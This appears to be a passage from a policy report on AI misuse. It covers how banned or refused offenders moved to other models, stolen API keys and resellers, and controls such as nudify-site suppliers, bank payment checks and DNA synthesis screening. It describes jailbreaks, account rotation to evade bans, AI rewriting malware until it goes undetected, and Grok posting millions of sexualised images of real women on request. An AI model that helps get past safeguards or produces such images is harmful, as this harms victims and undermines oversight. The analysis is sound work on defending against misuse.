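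ChatGPT is also unlikely to have caused a jump of that size at once. Offenders need time to learn a new tool, and Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of jailbreaks rose only some months after the release. If a model has a single break at the end of November, its estimate of ChatGPT's effect will include the effects of anything else that changed around then. Luu and Samuel found that the rise in scam reports remained after allowing for the price of Bitcoin, but they had no comparison series, such as a kind of abuse that AI could not assist. The number of reports also depends on how many people report. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new customers could raise the count without any increase in attacks.

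The evidence comes from different periods, which resolves much of the remaining conflict. The abuse data end in October 2023, about a year before forum members began to complain that jailbreaks were failing. Even if AI caused the whole increase, safeguards were weaker then, so we cannot use the result to judge whether the later ones worked.

### Where refused and banned users went

AI companies can read users' requests directly, which gives them information that forum posts and abuse reports cannot. Their threat reports describe users they caught and banned, and occasionally what those users did next.

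OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case of a refusal that failed to prevent an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese open models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. An organisation with those resources did not need ChatGPT to plan the campaign, and the user had already drafted most of the plan.

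Displacement in this case was close to complete, since the refusal seems to have prevented little or nothing. Yet the campaign did little harm. The videos that OpenAI found had a handful of views each, and according to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Those removals may have limited the operation.

In another case from the same report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven posts in the same minute with one prompt, and six of them appeared on X from different accounts. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the text came from the same source, the difference in reach came almost entirely from the accounts.

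Other banned users returned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions for what appeared to be other companies' video models. OpenAI was increasingly finding users who combined several models. Commercial resellers make returning easier. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, proxy services sell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, through large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 at once. Its customers included AI developers who wanted to copy Claude's abilities into their own models, but a fraudster could use the same kind of service. The reseller spreads the cost of replacing accounts over all its customers, so a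 ban that would seriously delay one person hardly affects any of them.

### Stolen access

Offenders can also use someone else's account. Businesses connect their software to AI models with an API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password, and the AI provider bills the key's owner for its use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a criminal trade in stolen keys. Thieves find them in public code, mobile apps and badly protected servers, then use them or sell them to resellers.

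In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking political activist attacked European parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, accessing AI only through stolen keys. The activist built a scanner to find exposed keys and a system to rotate between them, so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they had broken into and switched their own work to those keys. They used one for about three weeks.

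Someone with a stolen API key gets free computing and sends requests under the key owner's identity. Identity checks on API accounts don't prevent this, because they assume that the person who passed the check is the one sending the requests. If the provider notices the abuse, it will first find the victim's name, not the thief's.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that security researchers at Symantec put a decoy AI service on the internet and recorded more than 127,000 requests, most of them from people or programs searching for open models or trying stolen keys. One operator sent the decoy complete instructions for an automated attacker, which would use the hijacked model to find targets, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The instructions included a jailbreak meant to stop a commercial model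 from refusing, because the operator had to defeat the model's safeguards as well as gain free access to it.

A Russian-speaking criminal group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. Anthropic says that the group wanted an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen approaches, but never got it. The group could easily replace ordinary access because thousands of customers hold keys, but very few organisations could have given it the unreleased model, so access to that model was a choke point.

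Anthropic also found that, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse it reported involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. It credits their stronger cybersecurity safeguards. If so, offenders stayed on the company's weaker, less protected models, which is a form of displacement. But offenders using Fable and Mythos could also have been better at hiding their misuse.

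Buyers of stolen access also face risks. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" subscriptions, passed its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their real Anthropic logins. The group then sold those logins to other resellers.

### When AI weakens other obstacles

AI can also help offenders get round opportunity measures with less effort. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to check whether security products had begun to recognise its malware. If they had, AI agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Attackers used to need days or weeks to rework malware after it was detected. Automation shortens r in the takedown formula, r/(r + t).

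The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model had also automated opening fraudulent accounts on marketplaces and currency exchanges. Its software read the confirmation emails, completed the identity checks, and used paid services to solve CAPTCHAs. An opportunity measure that relies on an online form is therefore more vulnerable to AI than one that requires a person to appear at a counter or receive a parcel.

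### Offenders whom nobody sees

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," which seems to contradict the forum study. It argues that single operators now run campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic chose its cases because they were striking and says they are not typical misuse. It also profits if people believe its models are powerful, though a company has little to gain from publicising that criminals find its product useful. Hughes and colleagues chose threads without regard to success and found mostly failure and small gains.

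Both can be right if AI multiplies existing skill, because a few able people would then gain a great deal while most forum members gain little. Several of the operators Anthropic describes were far from beginners. One espionage group included students at a Chinese university's school of computing, one of whom had interned at a security company. The activist with the stolen keys is a better example of a small operator who achieved much more with AI, the kind of case the forum study would miss.

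Skilled offenders post little in public, and Hughes and colleagues did not study private or invitation-only groups. They accept that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord, but argue that useful tools eventually reach the public forums as products or guides, as booters did. This argument is persuasive for tools that people can sell to beginners, but weaker for methods that make more money when kept secret and for AI agents that a capable person can direct without buying anything.

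Providers, by contrast, see offenders only while they are customers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis does not cover accounts that Anthropic never detected, and the company cannot distinguish a person who stopped after a refusal from one who moved to an open model. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had continued because the user came back to have a report edited.

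This gives a lower bound on the displaced fraction d, but no upper bound. Suppose a provider bans 100 people who would each have committed one offence with its model, and later discovers that 15 of them committed it by other means. Then d is at least 0.15, but it could be as high as 1, because nobody knows what the other 85 did. If other AI companies found 30 of those 85 committing the same offences with their models, the lower bound would rise to 0.45. Anthropic and OpenAI already share information about offenders with other companies, but neither has published such a count, and it would still miss people who run open models on their own computers.

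## Case studies of control points outside the AI model

An AI company usually can't see what a user does after it bans them, but the user may still need a website, a bank account or a laboratory supplier to cause harm. Governments and companies have tried to control access to such services to prevent sexual deepfakes, fraud and biological weapons.

### Nudify services and their suppliers

"Nudify" services turn ordinary photographs into sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or in a sexual act. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, searched for such services in March 2026 and found 181 websites, which together drew about 40 million visitors a month (*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). The count includes face-swapping and clothes-changing tools that lack safeguards, so some of the visitors had harmless purposes.

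These sites depend on ordinary companies. The table combines ISD's survey with source-code checks of 85 sites from Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

| What the operator needs | Main suppliers | Can the operator replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Cloudflare (104 of 181 sites), Vercel (28) | Yes, quickly |
| A web address | Namecheap (65 of 181) | Yes, from many other sellers |
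| A sign-in system | Google (53 of 85) | Yes, with an email address and password |
| Payment | Card processors, cryptocurrency exchanges, Telegram | Yes, and many already have |
| A place in an app store | Apple, Google | Only by sending users to a website or disguising the app |

Cloudflare and Vercel serve about three-quarters of the sites, but they are a weaker choke point than that share suggests. ISD notes that operators build their sites with standard software that they can quickly move to another company. The spam shops could replace their domain registrar just as easily.

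Payment was the spam shops' weak point, and nudify operators have partly worked around it. ISD followed the payment process on 28 of the busier nudify sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons lead to a cryptocurrency purchase, so the card company may never learn what the customer bought. One site recruits people to take payments through their personal Venmo, Cash App or Revolut accounts and promises them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. At least four of the 28 sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users buy through Apple or Google. Apple and Google could stop those purchases, but doing so would also cut off everyone who spends Stars on other things.

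Advertising is easier to restrict, but it accounts for little of the traffic. About half of the visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, meaning the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. A quarter came from search engines, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display adverts. These shares understate the importance of advertising, because someone who first arrives through an advert may return directly. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports more than 25,000 adverts for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta prohibits them. Visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October.

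Apple and Google have acted more visibly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, identified 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store. Apple and Google removed most of them, yet ISD found others with simple searches in March. The same searches found nothing in June. In July the companies received cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that WIRED has since found a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. Sherman campaigns against these apps, but the finding fits ISD's warning that searching for words like "undress" misses apps that offer the same function under a blander description. Nobody has published usage counts from before and after the removals, so the effect of the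 removals on the number of images is unknown.

When a supplier drops a site used only for nudification, this has almost no effect on honest users. Dropping general tools would affect them more, because clothing retailers use some of the same software to show garments on models.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was the best-known forum for sexual deepfakes. It launched in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community, and had over 650,000 users by the time it closed, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). It closed in early May 2025. Its operators blamed data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider", which they did not name. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without the subject's consent.

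Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement to three other forums. On each forum, they compared the deepfake section with a mix of other pornography sections, weighted to follow the deepfake section closely before the closure. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the combined effect of the new law and the closure. They also repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if it had been the affected one, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

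Activity rose on all three sites. One forum, called Website A in the paper, had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new contributors. On Website B, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week. The "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained about 3,300 posts a week, and in a sample of its threads 86% of the opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake. No comparison section showed a larger relative gap, but 4chan had so few of them that this result would occur by chance one time in ten.

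The study's conclusion that the activity moved is plausible, but much of the increase probably had other causes. MrDeepfakes hosted 48,734 posts in about seven years, or some 130 a week. Even if the site was much busier than that at the end, its closure alone seems unlikely to have added 737 posts a week to one forum and thousands to another. AI tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would raise deepfake posts relative to other pornography whether or not MrDeepfakes had closed. The timing also weakens the conclusion, because Website A began to pull ahead in mid-March, before the closure or the law, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. The study gives good evidence that the closure and the law did not reduce activity on the surviving forums. It does not give d, the displaced fraction, because nobody counted how many former MrDeepfakes users stopped.

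### Grok

Making and spreading a sexual deepfake usually takes four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, combined all four. A user replied to a woman's photograph with an instruction, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

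Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that counted anyone in swimwear, and put the total at about three million, including images of men and children.

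X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. About a week later, TechSpot (2026) reported, it stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

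Requests fell sharply. ISD counted over 428,000 posts from November to the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, including about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Most of the posts date from before 11 January, so the first limit may have contributed to the fall, but the second came too late to explain the end of the peak. Requests may also have fallen partly because the fad was passing, a possibility Landes considered for hijacking.

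The limits did not stop all the images. By late March, ISD had the impression that Grok no longer complied. Fontana and colleagues checked this by examining 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok made an image. In 1,526 of them (3%), a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. The January estimates imply 41% and 65%, but they counted every sexualised image, whatever the user had asked for, so the figures are not comparable. Without an earlier measurement by the same method, nobody can say how much of the fall in sexualised images the limits caused.

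The abuse that remained came disproportionately from a few people. Nine of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. X could have removed that fifth by closing nine accounts, provided the owners did not open new ones. X can also remove images after publication. In an earlier audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X quickly removed intimate images that researchers reported for breach of copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual.

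The paywall also stopped honest users who did not pay from making images that were not sexualised. By the two estimates, these made up between a third and three-fifths of the images from the surge.

### A tool for anyone and a tool that takes skill

Someone whom Grok refused could use a nudify site, which also takes no skill. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that the first few pictures are free and require only an email address. The switching cost s of making the image is therefore close to zero. It is higher for the kind of harassment Grok allowed, because the offender has to post the picture under the victim's photograph from an account that X can suspend.

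Running an open-weight model at home takes more effort, and 4chan's request board shows how much that effort limits people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 80,366 posts collected from the board over 41 days in early 2026. Most users could not make the images themselves, so they posted a photograph and asked others to do it. The study found answers to only 22.6% of the 16,876 requests, though the true share is probably higher because the matching relied on recognising faces. The 61 most active named providers made about a fifth of the 24,105 deepfakes, and one of them made 780.

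The board therefore produced about 590 deepfakes a day, while Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images a day at its peak. The comparison is rough because 4chan is one forum of many and its images were far more explicit. Even so, a more than 300-fold difference suggests that most people who used Grok this way were opportunistic and would not have learned to run a model.

That barrier is getting lower. Cui and colleagues note that offenders once needed about 20 photographs of a person to adapt an image model, and now need one. Seventeen of the 61 active providers taught others how to do it. Non-celebrities made up 56% of the people depicted, compared with under 5% in earlier studies of other sites, partly because 4chan has no celebrities-only rule.

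Companies that host open models have had little success in withdrawing them. After the hosting site Civitai banned deepfakes of real people, about 5,000 models for making them moved to the larger site Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Cui and colleagues found that the original host had at least once deleted 63% of the sexual models shared on one archive, but all of them were still available. Controls on hosting, payment or app stores do not affect someone who already has a model on a home computer.

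### Deepfake laws at the end of 2026

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them promptly when victims report them. Britain goes further, and since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime there to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent in April, makes it an offence to supply nudification tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image. In September the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against such images.

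The European Union's ban on nudification systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban regulates the tool, since it applies to AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing nudified images. The maximum fine is €35 million. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) summarises a WIRED report of an audit by Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis, which found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. Eight removed clothing from a test picture, and six removed all of it for free. The only safeguard was a checkbox to confirm consent.

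The audit showed that the site operators did not comply voluntarily, but it took place in the first days of the ban, too early to show whether enforcement will work. Many of the operators are hard to fine. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it surveyed, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. Regulators may find it easier to pursue the hosting companies and app stores, which have offices and assets in Europe.

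### Phone numbers and bulk accounts

Fraudsters need accounts to reach victims, and most large platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number. Sellers rent out numbers for the few minutes that verification takes, so this friction has a market price. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked these prices across hundreds of platforms for a year. Verifying a fake account cost an average of about $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. The Japanese price is probably higher because SIM cards in Japan are expensive and buyers have to prove their identity.

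A thousand fake accounts cost about $100 with British phone numbers and almost $5,000 with Japanese ones. Whether the price deters someone depends on how much they earn from each account. A spammer who makes a few cents per account would give up at the Japanese price, but a romance fraudster who takes thousands of pounds from one victim could easily afford it. Strict rules in one country also push buyers towards another country's numbers, unless platforms treat cheap numbers with more suspicion.

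Platforms can also raise offenders' costs. In 2014 Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts to study the trade in them. Prices had fallen by 30% to 40% while sellers used free internet phone numbers, and they stayed low until Google penalised the carriers that sellers abused most. Neither price study measured fraud, so they show that a control can raise offenders' costs but not that it prevents crime.

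Singapore's government set up a register of the names that organisations may use when they send text messages, and reported that scams by text fell by 64% between late 2021 and the spring of 2022. But police recorded 46,563 scams of all kinds in 2023, up from 31,728 in 2022. Scammers were already moving to messaging apps and social media, so the register may have prevented some fraud even though the total rose. These totals don't show how much fraud moved from text messages to other channels.

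Registration also burdens honest users. Small organisations must pay to register a sender name, and people without their own phone can be locked out of services that require one.

### Payee checks, payment delays and bank liability

A cloned voice may persuade a victim to make a payment, but it does not change the name on the receiving account. In 2020 Britain's largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the account and warns of a mismatch. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversaw the scheme, said that some fraud then moved to firms that did not offer the check, and ordered about 400 more firms to join by October 2024. SurePay, which sells a similar check in the Netherlands, reports an 81% fall in the one type of fraud its check targets. The European Union has required such a check on euro transfers since October 2025.

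British banks also gained more time and a stronger motive to act in October 2024. They can hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days, and they are liable for most losses, up to £85,000 a claim, when a customer is tricked into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for launderers among its own customers.

The banks' trade body, UK Finance, publishes annual totals for these frauds. The last column divides losses by cases.

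| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583.2 million | £2,976 |
| 2022 | 207,372 | £485.2 million | £2,340 |
| 2023 | 232,429 | £459.7 million | £1,978 |
| 2024 | 185,733 | £450.7 million | £2,427 |

Cases fell by 20% in 2024, but bank liability applied only in the last three months of that year, so it can explain little of the fall. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the rule, cases fell by a further 8% from a year earlier while losses rose by 12%. This suggests that the banks stopped more of the small frauds than the large ones. The figures are weak evidence for or against the rule because they have no comparison group and depend on how many victims report. They also do not separate frauds that used AI from the rest.

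Some fraud may have moved to cards. In 2024 losses from criminals using stolen card details online rose by about £39 million, while losses from the bank-transfer frauds in the table fell by £9 million. UK Finance linked part of the rise to fraudsters who talk victims into reading out the one-time codes that approve a card payment. The card fraudsters may not be the same people who committed the transfer frauds, so this is only weak evidence of displacement. The British liability rule also does not cover transfers abroad or cryptocurrency. Launderers can move too. Many sellers did so after Telegram closed Huione Guarantee, a marketplace for laundering services, in 2025.

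These controls delay or inconvenience honest customers. A bank that holds a suspicious payment may delay a house deposit or payroll, and a payee check warns people who have typed a nickname or an old company name. Banks that fear liability may also close accounts on weak evidence. But in the rule's first months, victims recovered nearly nine-tenths of the money lost in the cases it covered.

AI is weakening identity checks on people opening bank accounts. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated identity documents and faces to pass remote checks. Fraudsters can also coach victims to ignore payment warnings, and a convincing AI-generated voice makes that easier. A payment delay is less vulnerable to both tactics because it gives the victim time to call the relative being impersonated.

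### Gene-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order are an obvious control point for biological weapons, since many plots would need material from one of them. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Gene synthesis screening is widespread but incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen both orders and customers. The group has long estimated that its members represent about 80% of the world's capacity, but this figure doesn't measure how well they screen. In a test carried out with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers placed orders that thorough checks should have stopped, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. Someone planning an attack needs only one supplier, so the companies with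 the weakest screening matter more than the average.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could undermine screening software, which recognises a dangerous protein largely by its similarity to known ones. They used openly available AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. Four screening programs did not reliably detect these versions. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

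The researchers told the software makers and screening companies before publishing, and together they developed and distributed a patch. The patched programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to keep their harmful function. The remaining 3% is a reason to check customers as well as sequences. The team also put its most sensitive data behind an approval process instead of publishing it. The patch took months and reached companies through a handful of software makers, so having few suppliers helped the defence in this case. The patch did nothing about companies that do not screen.

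The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are weaker than the screening technology. In 2024 the US government told researchers who receive federal money to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory in the United States.

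Most customers hardly notice screening. The burden falls mostly on scientists who study dangerous microbes, because they have to document who they are and why they need the material, and their orders take longer. The companies pay for software and for specialists to review false alarms. A company that screens carefully therefore charges more or earns less than a competitor that does not, which is the main argument for a legal requirement.

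### Concentration and the effect of AI

| | Sexual deepfakes | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of suppliers | High in hosting and app stores, low in payment | High in banking, low in phone numbers | High, with a minority outside the consortium |
| Can offenders avoid the step? | Yes, with an open model at home | Rarely; the money has to arrive somewhere | Difficult, unless a supplier does not screen |
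| Effect of AI on the control | Makes outside suppliers unnecessary | Helps offenders open accounts and coach victims | Defeated the software until the repair |
| Evidence that the control reduces harm | Weak; activity rose elsewhere after one closure | Moderate for single types of fraud, weak for the total | None from real attacks, only tests of the screening |

As with the methamphetamine suppliers, a company's market share is a poor guide to whether it can stop an offence. That depends on whether the offender can skip the step the company controls or buy it elsewhere. A bank with a small market share can matter more to offenders than Cloudflare does to the nudify sites, if it is the one that opens accounts without asking questions. AI has let people make sexual images without any supplier, but a plotter with the best AI model still has to obtain physical material.

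That advantage for biosecurity may shrink for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Manufacturers now sell benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. If those machines become common and do not screen what they make, DNA synthesis will move out of suppliers' control, as image generation already has.

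## What the evidence predicts for API and open-weight controls

The effect of a control on an API model depends on how many blocked offenders switch to an open-weight model and how much harm they do with it. Nobody has measured either for AI misuse, but the evidence on displacement indicates what would raise or lower each.

### When a blocked offender switches

An offender sets up an open model once and can gain from it with every offence. If they plan n offences, switching pays when

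n × (B′ − C′) > s

Suppose a spammer would clear $30 per campaign by the new route (B′ − C′, the reward minus the cost of an offence) and would need $200 worth of time and equipment to set up the model (s, the switching cost). The spammer would profit from switching by the seventh campaign, or by the first if someone sold ready-made access for $20. Cheaper access therefore adds mostly opportunistic offenders, because committed ones plan enough offences to switch anyway.

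The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three predictors of displacement: offenders' motivation, their familiarity with the alternative and their nearness to it. Motivation varies among AI misusers as it does among other offenders, but the other two predictors favour switching to open models. Users type requests to an open model as they do to ChatGPT, so they have little to learn beyond installing it, and they can reach the download page as easily as any other website. The remaining obstacles are hardware, skill and the quality of the model's answers. Forum members who tried offline models in 2025 complained about hardware and quality.

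The natural experiments suggested that it also matters whether the motive fades during a delay and whether anyone profits from supplying a substitute. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), describes one supplier, Venice.ai, which commissioned a version of a French open model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and customers do not need to install anything.

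### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, 1,000 people misuse an API model, and each does one unit of harm. 700 are opportunistic and 300 are committed. A new control blocks 90% of each group, and some of the people it blocks switch to an open model. The table compares a wide capability gap, where the open model is awkward to use and people who switch do 60% as much harm, with a closed gap, where the open model is as good as the API model. All the numbers are invented.

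| | Wide gap | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who get past the API control | 100 | 100 |
| Opportunistic people who switch | 63 (10% of 630) | 252 (40% of 630) |
| Committed people who switch | 216 (80% of 270) | 256.5 (95% of 270) |
| Harm per person who switches | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total harm, from 1,000 before the control | 267 | 609 |
| Fall in harm | 73% | 39% |
| Displaced fraction, d | 19% | 57% |

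The control blocks 90% of the people in both columns, so counting blocked users would not reveal the difference. When the gap closes, 189 more people in the opportunistic group switch. Most committed offenders had already switched, so only about 40 more of them do.

The 10% is close to the 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers who moved to Bitcoin. The 80% has less support because the nearest figure is the 66% of surveyed OxyContin users who had switched to another opioid, and addiction is a poor guide to how persistent fraudsters will be.

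Assuming that everyone does equal harm is generous. If each committed offender does ten times as much harm as an opportunistic one, the falls in harm shrink to 54% and 14%. Assuming that 90% are blocked may be generous too. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports a test of how 27 models, most of them open-weight, responded to requests for help with terrorism. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Offenders may also use open and API models for different parts of an offence, depending on which handles each part best, which weakens a control on either.

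The effect of an opportunity measure depends much less on the capability gap if the measure acts on a step that every offender must take. Suppose that banks' payment delays stop half of the harm, whichever model the offender used, and that a tenth of the harm they stop moves to other banks. Harm then falls by 45%, which is less than the API control achieves when the gap is wide and slightly more than it achieves when the gap has closed. If the two measures work independently, using both cuts harm by 85% with a wide gap and 67% with a closed one.

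### How far open models trail API models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed public measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, which a model must attack from start to finish, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models from 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

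Tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agree with AISI's. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability, and equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in general ability.

The newest figures do not show the gap shrinking further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. On general ability, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight. It also notes that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate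 the measured gap.

A gap in months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability, because progress is uneven. Some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish its weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

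For the hardest attacks, the wide-gap column is the better guide for now, and it applies to each new ability for perhaps four to ten months. After that, the closed-gap column applies to offenders who can run the open model. On the example's numbers, a control kept in place for two years cuts harm by an average of about 48% if the gap closes after six months, and 56% if it closes after twelve.

None of these measurements covers voice cloning or fake nude images, but the closed-gap column probably already applies to both. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trail the best AI models by a year or less.

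### What a strong open model costs to run

At advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

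Epoch AI gives an example closer to a crime. Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a security flaw before the update reaches users, and GLM-5.3 used that code to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. That price would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group, which could use one attack against many victims. One opportunity measure would be to get updates to users sooner, which would leave attackers less time to exploit a flaw.

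Low running costs reduce C′ and leave the switching cost as the main barrier, which is high for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The Combating Terrorism Center article calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone could remove a large model's refusals and sell access to it over the internet.

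The predicted effect of an API control depends on whether hosted services offer open models with the ability an offender wants. If none do, the cost of hardware keeps the switching rate for most opportunistic offenders close to 10%, even if the open model is excellent. If such services exist, the rate could rise to 40% or more without any improvement in the model. But a hosted service, like an API, is run by a company that can keep records, refuse requests and receive a court order.

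### Whom withholding a model delays

Restrictions also delay people who would use a model for defence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies for a finished model:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the model behind an API or an approval process.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
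- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once with safeguards that users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once with hardly any safeguards.

Commey scores each policy by its benefits, minus the harm it allows and a one-off loss because nobody can recall published weights. The harm depends on how soon different people would get an equivalent model anyway. Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S per year and defenders at rate λ_D, through theft, resellers or another company's release. The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

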